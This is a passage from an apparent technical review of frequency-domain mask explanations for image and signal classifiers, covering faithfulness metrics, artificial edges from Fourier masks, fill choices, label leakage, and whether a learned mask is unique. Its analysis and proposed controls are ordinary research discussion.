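| Spoken digits | 0.207 | 0.557 | 0.907 | 3.94 | 6.07 |
| Physical activity | 0.245 | 0.845 | 0.854 | 3.58 | 4.91 |
| Epilepsy (EEG) | 0.819 | 0.861 | 0.928 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Heart rhythm (ECG) | 0.811 | 0.888 | 0.868 | 0.94 | 1.28 |
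| Sleep stage (EEG) | 0.289 | 0.619 | 0.746 | 5.44 | 5.44 |

FreqMask was the simplest method on average, with a mean rank of 1.5, but only fourth on faithfulness, with a mean rank of 4.0. FLEXtime's mean ranks were 2.7 for simplicity and 1.8 for faithfulness. Only three of the six tasks show a trade-off between the two methods. For gender, digits and epilepsy, FreqMask was simpler but less faithful than FLEXtime. For sleep, FLEXtime was more faithful at the same complexity.

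A simpler mask isn't always less faithful. On the ECG data, the simpler mask did no worse, with 0.888 against 0.868, but this is weak evidence because random frequencies already scored 0.811, leaving little room to separate good masks from bad ones. The activity data are stronger evidence, since random frequencies scored only 0.245. The two methods scored almost the same there, at 0.845 and 0.854, although FreqMask had an effective number of about 36 frequencies, compared with 136 for FLEXtime.

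On digits, FreqMask's complexity of 3.94 corresponds to about 51 frequencies, but the faithfulness test keeps 400. If most of the other weights are at or near zero, their order is close to arbitrary, and most of the 400 are frequencies that the mask never selected. The score of 0.557 then doesn't measure how well the 51 frequencies preserve the prediction. A fairer test would give the classifier the signal after applying each mask.

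FreqRISE, which estimates the importance of each frequency from many random masks, shows the opposite mismatch. Its complexity on digits was 8.17, close to the maximum of 8.29 for 4,001 frequencies, because it gives almost every frequency some importance. Yet its top 10% of frequencies scored 0.858 on faithfulness. Complexity is measured as entropy, which includes the many small importance values that the faithfulness test leaves out.

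The complexity of FLEXtime's masks also depends heavily on the threshold of its penalty, which was 10% for digits. A mask spread evenly over 10% of the frequencies has an entropy of 5.99, and FLEXtime's was 6.07. Training both methods with several thresholds would produce a curve for each and show whether FLEXtime is still more faithful when its masks are as small as FreqMask's.

### Results on images

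Kolek and colleagues came closer to a full curve with CartoonX. For 100 random ImageNet images, they ordered the coefficients by relevance, kept the most relevant and replaced the rest with noise. They measured distortion as the distance between the classifier's output vectors before and after the replacement. As they kept more coefficients, starting from none, distortion fell fastest for CartoonX. When they instead replaced the most relevant coefficients first, distortion also rose fastest for CartoonX.

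CartoonX ranks wavelet coefficients while the other methods rank pixels, so its advantage might come from the wavelets themselves. Kolek and colleagues tested this by keeping random coefficients and found that random wavelets were not inherently more efficient than random pixels. This control is useful but easy to beat. Keeping the largest coefficients would be a stricter comparison, because a few of them capture much of a photograph.

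They also trained CartoonX and the corresponding pixel mask at several values of λ and plotted distortion against the L1 sum divided by the number of entries. CartoonX had lower distortion and a sparser mask at every value. This is better evidence than one pair of masks because the advantage held across settings. But the plot still compares a fraction of wavelet coefficients with a fraction of pixels, and an L1 sum can be small because the weights shrank, even if few of them are zero.

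The classifier also affects the trade-off. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) studies heatmaps made from pixel gradients. It takes the Fourier transform of each heatmap and calculates the power-weighted average frequency, which is higher for grainier heatmaps. It measures faithfulness by how much a method's average frequency differs from the plain gradient's.

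In a small network with ReLU units, which set negative signals to zero and so have a sharp corner in their response, the plain gradient scored 0.390. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, lowered this to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. Mehrpanah and colleagues then trained the same architecture with a rounded version of ReLU. The plain gradient of this second network scored 0.202 with no gap, so it was simpler than SmoothGrad on the first network and, by this measure, perfectly faithful.

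The measure of faithfulness is crude, because the plain gradient has no gap by definition and two very different heatmaps can have the same average frequency. The rounded network is also a different classifier, so rounding doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one. But the result suggests that a designer can make explanations simpler by changing the network instead of smoothing the explanation afterwards. This is a reason to draw a separate trade-off curve for each classifier when studying frequency masks.

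### When a sparse mask is hard to read

Researchers often treat sparsity as evidence of readability. *Smaller is Better* states that higher sparsity leads to "more comprehensible and human-friendly explanations". *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) measures sparsity as the maximum of a heatmap divided by its mean and associates a high value with easier comprehension. This is plausible for a heatmap because a small highlighted area directs the viewer to one part of a picture that remains visible, whereas a sparse Fourier mask removes most of the picture.

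The single-image masks of Karantzas and colleagues, which were very sparse but left only unrecognisable texture, separate the two properties most clearly.

In a less extreme case, Brüsch and colleagues added a smoothness penalty to FLEXtime on the sleep recordings and judged the resulting masks easier to comprehend. Total variation fell from 16.60 to 7.04, but entropy hardly changed, from 5.44 to 5.38, so any gain in readability did not come from sparsity. Faithfulness fell from 0.746 to 0.724, but the standard errors were about 0.02 each, so the drop may be due to chance.

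Karantzas and colleagues think the unrecognisable images support the view that networks classify in a fundamentally different way from people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) had made a similar argument about pixels in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 could classify images with at least 99% confidence from subsets averaging less than 5% of the pixels. They also asked four people to classify 100 images with 5%, 30% and 50% of the pixels visible, and concluded that the sparse subsets lacked features meaningful to people.

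Carter and colleagues defend showing such subsets by arguing that an explanation should report what the model uses, whether or not it looks natural to people. An explanation that always looks sensible would hide a classifier's reliance on nonsense. New networks trained only on sparse subsets also did well on sparse test images, so the subsets carried usable information, although the choice of pixels can itself reveal the label. But the subsets were specific to one network. A ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of its own 5% subsets correctly, while a second ResNet-18 with a different random start classified only 25.8% of them correctly.

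The opposite view is that an explanation fails if nobody can understand it. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) defines understandability by whether the intended recipient, usually a person, can understand the explanation. It recommends changing only a few features, in a space that people can interpret. People often cannot interpret individual Fourier coefficients. Kolek and colleagues likewise describe an explanation as a simplified signal that people can interpret, and count unreadable CartoonX pictures as failures. However, they concede that the network may have based its decision on something no person could interpret.

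Both views have merit, but sparsity alone could explain why people did not recognise the filtered images. A better experiment would show people and the network two versions of each image with the same number of frequencies, one keeping those selected by the learned mask and the other keeping the lowest. If people did better on the second version and the network did better on the first, they would differ in which frequencies they can use.

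Requiring a mask to leave a recognisable picture does not ensure that it is faithful to the classifier. The complementary masks of Karantzas and colleagues left recognisable pictures, but the network misclassified almost half of them. Picard and colleagues warn that explanations people understand may still misrepresent the model. An unreadable mask can be a valid measurement of which frequencies are sufficient for a classifier, and enlarging it until the picture is recognisable would make that measurement less accurate.

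A reader can also look at a plot of the mask itself. One bright pair at 40 cycles shows that the classifier needs stripes of a particular width and direction, even if nothing in the filtered photograph is recognisable. How readable the plot is depends on the reader. Few people have names for the frequencies in a photograph of a dog, whereas a sleep researcher immediately recognises a 13 Hz peak in an EEG.

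Only a test with people can show how readable a mask is, and no one seems to have run such a test on learned Fourier masks for images. *ConEx* (2026), which explains classifiers through visual concepts, offers a possible template. Its additional user studies had 58 participants. In the understandability test, each participant saw an image with one concept highlighted and tried to match it to one of five candidate explanations from the same class, choosing up to three or none. They also judged whether each concept was recognisable and described the recognisable ones in a word or two.

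For frequency masks, asking people to predict the classifier's behaviour would be more informative. Participants could see a mask and guess whether the classifier's label would stay the same after a slight blur, a quarter turn or the removal of a band of frequencies. A control group would make the same guesses from the original photograph alone. If the participants who saw the mask did not guess more accurately, its sparsity would be of no use to them.

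## When a mask keeps the prediction for the wrong reason

A mask can preserve a classifier's prediction and still point to the wrong frequencies. Masking may create a pattern that the original image lacked, or produce an image so unlike the training data that the classifier's output has little to do with what it learned. Because the mask is optimised to preserve a known label, it may also encode that label itself. None of these failures lowers the retained class probability, so a high score doesn't rule them out.

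### Patterns that masking creates

Fong and Vedaldi ran into the first problem when they gave every pixel its own unrestricted weight. In a photograph of a cup, the delete mask added swirls along the rim, and the network no longer recognised the image. In another photograph, a mask with a constant fill left a pole intact and added sharp patterns to the sky. An abrupt difference between the weights of neighbouring pixels creates an edge between image and fill, so an unrestricted mask can produce almost any outline. Constant and noise fills caused more trouble than blur because they contrast more sharply with the image.

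A keep mask can create the object it is supposed to find. In an example from Kolek and colleagues, an unrestricted pixel mask applied to a correctly classified photograph of a barn produced the outlines of a barn that was not in the photograph. The classifier still predicted "barn", but the mask did not explain how the classifier had recognised the real one.

To make such patterns hard to form, Fong and Vedaldi trained only 28 × 28 weights and enlarged the mask eightfold, penalised differences between neighbouring weights, and shifted the mask at random by a few pixels during training so that no pattern could depend on exact alignment. The resulting masks are coarse, which led Kolek and colleagues to mask shearlets instead.

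To measure the problem, Kolek and colleagues introduced the hallucination score:

HS = (edge pixels in the masked image that are not edge pixels in the original) / (edge pixels in the original)

They computed it for the same 500 photographs as the conciseness–preciseness score. Smooth pixel masks scored close to zero. ShearletX and WaveletX scored moderately higher on average, and unrestricted pixel masks scored far higher. At a score of about 0.01, hardly any artificial edges were visible.

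The score understates artificial edges when the mask is very sparse, because it divides by the number of edge pixels in the original image. If the original has 5,000 edge pixels and the masked image has 100, of which 60 are new, the score is only 0.012, although most of the visible edges are artificial. Dividing by the number of edge pixels in the masked image would give 0.6. Reporting both scores would be sensible.

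### What the edge theorems cover

Kolek and colleagues also prove that masking shearlets or wavelets creates no new edges, provided the image is continuous, meaning that it has unlimited resolution. For shearlets, they describe edges by the wavefront set WF(x), which contains every combination of a place and a direction in which the image x fails to be smooth. If x̂ is the image after masking with any bounded set of weights, then

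WF(x̂) ⊂ WF(x)

The proof depends on how quickly the coefficients shrink at finer scales. At a place and direction without an edge, they shrink faster than any power of the scale. Multiplying them by weights between 0 and 1 cannot make them larger, so no edge can appear there. The wavelet theorem uses a similar argument. Where the image is sufficiently smooth, the wavelet coefficients shrink at a certain minimum rate, and masking cannot make them shrink more slowly.

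The wavelet theorem is too broad as stated, because it covers every orthonormal wavelet of limited extent, including Haar. Suppose an image's brightness rises evenly from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. Setting the coarsest Haar coefficient, which compares the two halves, to zero adds 0.25 to the left half and subtracts 0.25 from the right. The brightness then rises from 0.25 to 0.75 in each half, with a new edge in the middle where it drops back to 0.25. The theorem holds only for smooth wavelets, which is consistent with the large squares that Kolek and colleagues saw when they used Haar.

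The shearlet proof has a smaller gap. It assumes that transforming the masked image again gives exactly the masked coefficients, which is not generally true of a redundant transform. The conclusion probably still holds, because shearlets that differ greatly in place, scale or direction hardly overlap.

A digital image has only a few scales, so a theorem about infinitely fine scales is at best a guide, and the low hallucination scores are better evidence. The theorems also apply only to the picture shown to the reader, in which removed coefficients are set to zero. During training, the classifier receives noise in place of those coefficients, and the noise contains many patterns that were not in the original image.

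### Why a Fourier mask can create edges

The theorems don't carry over to Fourier masks. A shearlet coefficient describes one part of the image, so if the coefficients for that part are small, the image is smooth there. A Fourier coefficient describes the whole image, and the position of an edge depends on many coefficients together. Removing some of them can therefore make an edge appear somewhere else.

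The following counterexample, like the Haar one above, is the author's own derivation. For a row of N pixels, take the mask

m(k) = (1 + cos(2πka/N)) / 2

where a is a whole number of pixels. Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the two members of each conjugate pair have the same weight. Multiplying each coefficient F(k) by e^(−2πika/N) shifts the row a pixels to the right, and flipping the sign in the exponent shifts it to the left. The cosine is the average of these two factors, so the masked row is

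x_m(n) = ½ x(n) + ¼ x(n − a) + ¼ x(n + a)

with pixels that leave one end returning at the other. The mask returns the image at half strength, plus two quarter-strength copies shifted by a pixels either way. With N = 8 and a = 2, the mask is (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5). It turns the row (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has one bright pixel, into (0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0), which has three.

If the image shows one object on an empty background, each copy has a complete outline in a new place. The hallucination score would then be 2, provided the copies don't overlap the original and the edge detector picks up the fainter outlines. The formula also applies to continuous images, so no version of the edge theorem can hold for arbitrary bounded Fourier masks.

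Sparse masks make more copies than this one, which isn't sparse. Keeping only F(0) and F(4) in the same row gives (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), which turns the single bright pixel into a regular pattern. Every Fourier mask replaces the image with a weighted sum of shifted copies, and the copy that stays in place has a strength equal to the average mask weight. By the earlier estimate, the single-image masks of Karantzas and colleagues have a total weight of at most about 148. That is an average of at most about 0.23% in a 256 × 256 image, so almost everything in the masked image comes from displaced copies.

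The copies lie close together and merge into a blur when the surviving frequencies are all low, but they spread over the whole image when those frequencies are scattered across the spectrum. A repeated pattern is a texture, so a scattered sparse mask will make a texture out of nearly any photograph. The texture-like pictures that Karantzas and colleagues found are therefore poor evidence that the network prefers textures. One dark bar in a photograph can become a row of bars, and the classifier may respond to that row even though it wasn't in the photograph.

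Penalising differences between neighbouring mask weights helps, as it does for pixels. The cosine mask that produces a copy *a* pixels away goes through *a* cycles across the spectrum, and each cycle adds 2 to its total variation. A copy 64 pixels away therefore adds 128, while one 2 pixels away adds only 4. The penalty also makes the mask less precise in frequency, since a mask that must vary slowly can't separate a grille with 40 bars from one with 42. Randomly shifting the image doesn't help, because the copies move with it.

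Limiting a filter's length limits how far it can shift copies of the input. The 501-sample filters that Brüsch and colleagues used for spoken digits can't move anything by more than 250 samples if they are centred. They also reduce the oscillations that a sharp cut-off adds, known as the Gibbs phenomenon. For images, filters 33 pixels wide would keep every copy within 16 pixels of the original, but the mask would have to select bands of frequencies instead of single frequencies.

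### Images unlike the training data

Even a masked image without new edges may be unlike any image in the classifier's training data. For example, removing waves lowers contrast. If a mask keeps 10% of the image's energy, excluding the mean brightness, the standard deviation of the pixel values falls to about 32% of its original value. Training on ordinary photographs does not ensure that a classifier gives sensible predictions for such images.

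Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) examine what is wrong with this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. An earlier objection was that one cannot tell whether a classifier's confidence falls because information is missing or because the input is unusual. They reply that for a single trained model there are no two separate effects to tell apart. Replacing the features changed the output, and a model that had been trained on such edited inputs would be a different model.

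Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on things the data never determined, such as the random starting weights. Their example is a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. If an explanation method replaces the word with a special blank token, the result depends on the model's output for that token, which never occurred in the training data.

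For a frequency mask, the equivalent of the blank token is a uniform grey image. Nothing in a classifier's training ensures that it gives every class the same probability on such an image. Suppose it gives grey images a 0.9 probability of "bus". A mask for a photograph of a bus could then remove every wave and still keep nearly all of the original confidence, but this would not show that the classifier recognises buses by their mean brightness. Running the classifier on the grey image before training any masks quickly reveals this problem.

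### Choosing a fill value

A different fill can make the image less strange in one respect, but usually at the expense of another.

| Fill for a removed coefficient | What the classifier receives | How the mask can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | An image with fewer waves and less contrast | The prediction may depend on the response to flat, faint images |
| Random noise | An image with grain or static | A wave may seem necessary only because noise in its place is disruptive |
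| Average strength of neighbouring frequencies | A wave of similar strength, often in the wrong position | A low weight doesn't show that the classifier can do without energy at that frequency |
| Content from a generative model | A natural-looking image | The generator may restore the evidence that the mask removed |

The strength of the noise also matters. For CartoonX, Kolek and colleagues draw the noise from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as the coefficients at each scale. ShearletX instead uses a uniform distribution that extends one standard deviation either side of the mean. This distribution has a third of the variance, so the noise that replaces removed coefficients is weaker. Differences between the two methods' explanations could therefore come partly from the noise.

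Generated content is the only fill in the table designed to produce realistic images, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The concern in the CartoonX paper was that a generator might restore a car that the mask had deleted. With frequencies this could happen all the time. A generator given the low frequencies of a dog can add realistic fur, so the mask could drop the real high frequencies even if the classifier depended on fur. The mask would then show which frequencies the generator could not reconstruct. Kolek and colleagues preferred noise because its behaviour is simple and well understood, and accepted that this would make the images unrealistic.

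Hase and colleagues found that the choice of fill mattered somewhat for text classifiers, but much less than how the classifier was trained. They added a masked copy of every example to each training batch, keeping a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, and the classifiers became much more robust to missing words.

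The same training could work for images, with random conjugate pairs of frequencies masked instead of words. The training masks would need to be as sparse as the ones used for explanation, though. Learned Fourier masks may keep well under 1% of the frequencies, and training on images with half their frequencies would do little to prepare a network for that. The bigger problem is that the retrained network is a new classifier. That is acceptable for someone still building a system, who can deploy the retrained version, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a classifier already in use. The auditor's best available option is probably a simple fill plus a check of the fill alone.

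### When the mask carries the label

Retraining on masked inputs can introduce a new failure if the masks come from the explanation method instead of a random draw. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and the explanation method removes the pixels that contain it. A network retrained on the edited images can get the right answer from the position of the hole alone.

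They express the problem in terms of mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. With C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the masked image,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurately any network can classify the masked images. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixel values, which is what an evaluation is supposed to measure. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask. The third term offsets the second, but it is zero if one can determine the mask from the masked image.

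The mask's shape alone can carry nearly all the information needed to classify an image. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 only on the on/off masks from standard heatmap methods. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy is a fill that hides the mask by replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Heatmap methods can be ranked by removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. With a constant fill, the two rankings of eight methods had a correlation of about zero. The new fill raised the correlation to about 0.6. It also made retraining largely unnecessary, which cut the computing time by 99%. Researchers still use this test, called ROAD. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applies it to three ImageNet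 classifiers to limit leakage.

Averaging neighbours works for pixels because adjacent pixels are very similar. Neighbouring Fourier coefficients tend to have similar strengths but often very different phases, so they largely cancel out when averaged. Zero fill is even worse at hiding a Fourier mask, since transforming the masked image again shows exactly which coefficients are missing. Noise with the typical strength of each ring of frequencies would hide the mask better, but it has the drawbacks of noise already described.

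Leakage is most extreme when one network chooses the features and another learns to classify from them. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that L2X, an earlier method of this kind, could classify handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel. The first network identified the digit and encoded it in the choice of pixel, and the second learned to decode it. Their remedy, EVAL-X, evaluates the selections with a separate classifier trained on random subsets of the features, so that it has no chance to learn such a code.

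EVAL-X tests the selections against a substitute classifier, which may use different features from the one under study, as Hase and colleagues point out. It can also miss leakage. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes text explanations built deliberately to encode the label. These explanations, only ten tokens long, reached up to 83.7% accuracy on one dataset, high enough to pass the EVAL-X check.

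### Leakage with a frozen classifier

The results of these experiments don't apply directly to frequency masks, because in each experiment a network learned to read the masks. A frozen classifier can't learn a new code, but the optimiser has the label and the classifier's gradients, so it can search for frequencies the classifier already associates with that label.

A linear classifier shows how easily this can happen. Suppose it labels an image "goldfish" if a score is positive and "dog" if it is negative, and four waves in a photograph of a dog contribute 6, 5, −9 and −12. The total is −10, so the label is "dog". Keeping only the first two waves gives 11, and the label becomes "goldfish". If the score is just the sum of the waves' contributions, a mask can produce any label that at least one wave favours. An image with tens of thousands of waves will nearly always contain a few that favour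 the wrong class. A deep network is not linear, but adversarial attacks show that very small changes to an image can change its label.

The same selection exaggerates the evidence for correct labels. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that an explanation method with access to the true label can make that label more predictable from the selected features than from all of them, by leaving out features that count against it. In their hypothetical hospital note, a patient "denies chest pain". Removing "denies" might raise the estimated chance of readmission from 55% to 80%. A method that does not use the true label cannot produce such a gain on average, but one that uses the predicted label instead may still make that prediction look too certain for individual images.

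One recommendation is to choose features that keep the probabilities of all classes close to their original values. Two of the three distortion measures that Kolek and colleagues tried for CartoonX compare all the classes. The third, the squared change in the predicted label's probability, uses only that label, as does plain cross-entropy. Matching all the classes probably requires a larger mask, because the mask has to keep the evidence against the label too. Even then, the classifier may produce the same probabilities for different reasons. For example, a mask could delete the dog but create a dog-like texture that keeps the probability of "dog" at its original 0.95.

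### Two readings of the single-image masks

This possibility affects two of the main findings about Fourier masks. One is that a linear classifier identified an image's class from its mask alone with 83.87% accuracy. Karantzas and colleagues conclude that each class has its own essential frequencies. But they fitted every mask to its image's label, so masks for the same class may instead share a shape that makes the network favour that label, whatever the image contains.

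Their control, which shuffled the labels after training the masks, can't distinguish these explanations. The linear classifier failed on the shuffled labels, but it would fail under either explanation, because shuffling breaks the link between mask and label regardless of where the link came from. Photographs from different classes may also have different spectra. Training the same linear classifier on the magnitudes of the unmasked images would show how much of the 83.87% these differences could account for.

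Masks fitted on clean images also corrected the network's answer for 58.83% of the attacked versions. If the attack lies mostly outside the frequencies the mask keeps, filtering removes most of it. But the mask was trained towards the correct label, so it might push the network back to that label without removing much of the attack. Applying the mask from a photograph of one class to attacked photographs of other classes would test this. The mask itself would be pushing the network towards a label if the network often returned the class of the photograph the mask was fitted on.

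The class-level masks of Basile and colleagues are less open to this objection. They trained each mask to keep the label of clean images from its class and to restore the various original labels of attacked images that the network had wrongly assigned to that class. A mask that simply favoured one label could not do both. At test time, the network's initial prediction determines which mask to apply. That prediction is wrong for a successfully attacked image, so the choice of mask doesn't directly reveal the correct label, though it may offer a hint because attacks can turn some classes into certain others more often.

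These masks were less effective against PGD, the attack that pushes images further past the class boundary. Accuracy was 0.43 to 0.54 under PGD, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 under the two attacks that seek the smallest change. This is consistent with the masks working by weakening the attack, since more of a stronger attack would remain after masking.

### Fitting masks towards wrong labels

A more direct control is to train masks towards wrong labels. For a photograph of a dog that the network classifies correctly, one can train a mask with the same penalty, optimiser and stopping rule, but with "goldfish" as the label. Nothing else has to change if the loss is cross-entropy. The matching objective of Karantzas and colleagues must also use the original loss for "dog" as its target, because matching the original loss for "goldfish" would only keep the goldfish probability very low.

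Evaluations should report how often a mask can make the network return a wrong label with as much confidence as it originally had in the right one, for each number of surviving frequencies. If masks with 100 conjugate pairs succeed for 98% of the right labels and 3% of the wrong ones, success is good evidence that those frequencies supported the original prediction. If the rates are 98% and 90%, success is almost no evidence of this, because masks of that size can produce nearly any label.

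Some masks will produce a wrong label because the image contains real evidence for it, as a photograph of a dog beside a pond may for "goldfish". Repeating the test on images with the same magnitudes but random phases would help separate these cases, since such images contain no recognisable objects. If masks of the same size still produce "goldfish" on these images, the masks are creating the evidence.

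The wrong-label masks would also help explain why masks from different classes look different. One could train the linear classifier on masks fitted to the right labels, then test it on the mask that made the network classify a dog as a goldfish. A result of "dog" would mean that the mask's shape comes mainly from the photograph, while "goldfish" would mean that it comes mainly from the label given to the optimiser. In the second case, the mask might still describe which frequencies the network associates with goldfish in general, but it could not show what the network had detected in that photograph.

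Neither Karantzas and colleagues nor Basile and colleagues report running this control on clean images. The attack masks of Basile and colleagues are similar in that they preserve a wrong label, but the network already gave that label to the attacked image before masking. For the roughly 1,730 images and five classes of Karantzas and colleagues, the full control would require about 6,900 masks, or less than ten hours of computing at five seconds per mask.

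## Whether the mask is unique, and how to check it

Suppose a classifier recognises zebras by their stripes. It responds to the broad stripes on the body, at 20 cycles across the image, and to the narrow stripes on the legs, at 35 cycles, and either is enough. Write a and b for the mask weights on the two waves, and let the probability of "zebra" be

f(a, b) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

The probability is 1 with both waves present, and it stays 1 under the mask (1, 0), which keeps only the body stripes, and under (0, 1), which keeps only the leg stripes. The two masks are equally good because they have the same L1 penalty, and no mask with a smaller penalty preserves the full probability. Someone who saw only the first mask would conclude that the classifier relies on stripes of 20 cycles, and would wrongly expect it to fail when a bush hides the zebra's body.

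A sparse mask shows that a set of frequencies is sufficient for the prediction, but not that the classifier used them. Suppose a classifier scores an image by the strength of its strongest wave and predicts "zebra" when the score exceeds 1. If the body stripes have strength 3 and the leg stripes have strength 2, the score is 3 and the leg stripes don't affect it. A mask that keeps only the leg stripes is still sufficient, because the score is then 2 and the prediction is still "zebra".

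The number of equally good masks grows quickly with the number of interchangeable waves. If any 5 of 10 waves are enough, 252 masks work equally well, and two of them picked at random share only half their waves on average.

### How the optimiser settles on one mask

Small differences determine which of the zebra masks gradient descent returns. If the loss is 1 − f and λ = 0.2, the benefit of each wave is 1 minus the weight of the other. When both weights start at exactly 1, both benefits are zero, so the penalty lowers the weights together until they stop at (0.8, 0.8). This mask meets the conditions for a finished mask, even though its loss plus penalty is 0.36, compared with 0.2 for either single-wave mask.

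The balance at (0.8, 0.8) is unstable. With a step size of 0.01, any gap between the weights grows by 1% per step. Plain gradient descent from (1, 0.999) reaches (1, 0) after about 900 steps, while from (0.999, 1) it reaches (0, 1). At step 500, the first run is still at (0.87, 0.73). This unfinished mask gives a better idea of what the classifier responds to than the finished one does.

In a real photograph the two waves will differ slightly in strength, and the stronger one usually has the larger gradient. A run that starts from all ones and uses zero fill involves no randomness, so repeating it will give the same wave every time and cannot show whether the mask is unique.

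Starting values can also lead to a mask that is worse than the best one. Suppose the body stripes are sufficient alone, but the leg stripes are sufficient only together with a third wave, from the mane, with weight c:

f(a, b, c) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − bc)

With λ = 0.2, a run that starts at (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) ends at (0, 1, 1), which has a loss of 0.4. The mask (1, 0, 0) has half that loss, but no small change to the weights leads there. Comparisons of reruns should therefore include the total loss of each run. Different masks with the same loss are real alternatives, but a run that ends with a higher loss than another got stuck.

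Karantzas and colleagues write that they tested the stability of their masks "across different runs" and call this crucial to the reliability of their analyses. They don't report how much the masks overlapped, how many runs they did, or what differed between runs. If every run had the same starting weights, the masks were almost certain to be stable. Their complementary masks are more informative, because these preserved the prediction for just over half of the images. Each of those images therefore had at least two non-overlapping sets of frequencies that were sufficient for the prediction.

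### Checks that use masks alone

Each rerun needs different starting weights, for example random values between 0.5 and 1, with the same value for both members of a conjugate pair. Overlap is easiest to interpret as the share of one mask's frequencies that also appear in the other. A good baseline is the overlap between masks for different images of the same class. Random masks are a weaker baseline because learned masks tend to keep strong coefficients anyway, while two random masks that each keep 100 of 32,770 pairs share only 0.3 pairs on average.

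Ten runs that agree don't prove that the mask is unique. If only 5% of starting values lead to a different mask, ten runs have a 60% chance of missing it. When runs disagree, listing how often each frequency appears is more useful than averaging the masks. The average of the two zebra masks, (0.5, 0.5), has a loss of 0.25, although each of them has a loss of zero.

Rerun scores would also help interpret other comparisons. Basile and colleagues, in *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, found average cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.49 between clean and attack masks on CIFAR-10. If two clean masks for the same image, trained from different starts, had a similarity of 0.55, then 0.49 would be nearly as high as it could be. A similarity of 0.95 between the clean masks would mean the attack had changed the mask a great deal.

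The measured similarity also depends on the resolution at which the masks are compared. For Imagenette, Basile and colleagues shrank the masks from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 by averaging before they compared them, so each cell covers 49 frequencies. Two masks can then look very similar even if they share no frequencies, because the frequencies they keep are neighbours. This may partly explain why the Imagenette similarities, at 0.53 to 0.60, are higher than those for CIFAR-10. Reporting the overlap both before and after averaging would help distinguish masks that keep neighbouring frequencies from masks that keep distant ones.

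In the zebra example, the complement of the mask (1, 0) is (0, 1), which also preserves the prediction, so the mask isn't unique. If a complement doesn't preserve the prediction, the classifier can't do without the whole group of frequencies that the original mask keeps, but this would happen even if only one in a hundred of them were essential. Removing the kept frequencies from the mask one at a time, and running the classifier after each removal, shows which ones can be left out without changing the prediction.

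When the complement does preserve the prediction, it still contains nearly every frequency in the image, so it doesn't show which of them are responsible. Training a second mask with the first mask's frequencies fixed at zero identifies them. If the second mask is about as small as the first, the choice between them was arbitrary, but if it needs ten times as many frequencies, the first mask contains unusually concentrated evidence. This search is more direct than reruns because the optimiser can't reuse the first mask's frequencies.

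Training a deletion mask as well complements the keep mask, because for the zebra it has to remove both waves. It needs a different starting point, because at (1, 1) lowering one weight does not change the probability, so the optimiser removes nothing. Starting from 0.5 avoids this.

Deletion masks, by contrast, can miss frequencies that the classifier needs. If it needs both waves, removing one is enough, so the deletion mask marks only that one, while the keep mask marks both. A frequency that appears in the deletion mask but not in the keep mask is therefore a likely substitute for something the keep mask retained. It may also be an artefact, like the swirls that Fong and Vedaldi's deletion mask added to a cup.

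**Matched random masks.** A random mask of the same size is a weak control because it misses most of the image's energy. A stricter control swaps each kept pair for an unkept pair of nearly the same strength from the same ring of frequencies. The swapped mask has the same size, almost the same energy and the same balance of low and high frequencies. If swapped masks preserve the prediction nearly as often as learned ones, it hardly matters which frequencies the optimiser chose. The strongest coefficients may have no match of similar strength, in which case they have to stay in both masks, and their number is worth reporting.

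One check is to replace the classifier's trained weights with random ones and train a new mask on the same image. This mask can't reflect anything the classifier learned. A randomised network gives every class a similar probability, so for a fair comparison λ should be set to give masks of the same size instead of the same loss. Batch-normalisation layers also need new running averages, since the old ones describe the trained network's activations.

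Some overlap with the original mask is expected, because the gradient of a mask weight contains the strength of the wave in the image, which is the same for both networks. The architecture can also favour some frequencies even before training. But if the overlap is as high as it is between two reruns on the trained network, the mask mostly describes the photograph. The control that fits masks towards wrong labels instead tests whether a mask of that size could have produced any answer.

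### Other ways to find the frequencies

Methods that do not train a mask have different blind spots, which makes them useful for comparison.

The simplest method removes frequencies one at a time. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) removed each frequency in turn from all the images of a class and recorded how much the loss rose. They ranked the frequencies by this rise and called the top few per cent a dominant frequency map. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they tested a ResNet-18 on images that kept only the top 5% of frequencies. It still recognised 80% of the zebras, but the share of oxen it recognised fell from 92% with the original images to 2%, and the share of wagons fell from 80% to zero.

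The network may need more than 5% of the frequencies to recognise the wagons, or the ranking may have missed the right ones. A ranking can miss frequencies that matter, as in the zebra example, where removing either wave alone has no effect, so both would rank at the bottom with the irrelevant frequencies. The ranking was the problem for airliners, which also did badly, since the group search described earlier found a mask of about the same size that kept most of them recognisable.

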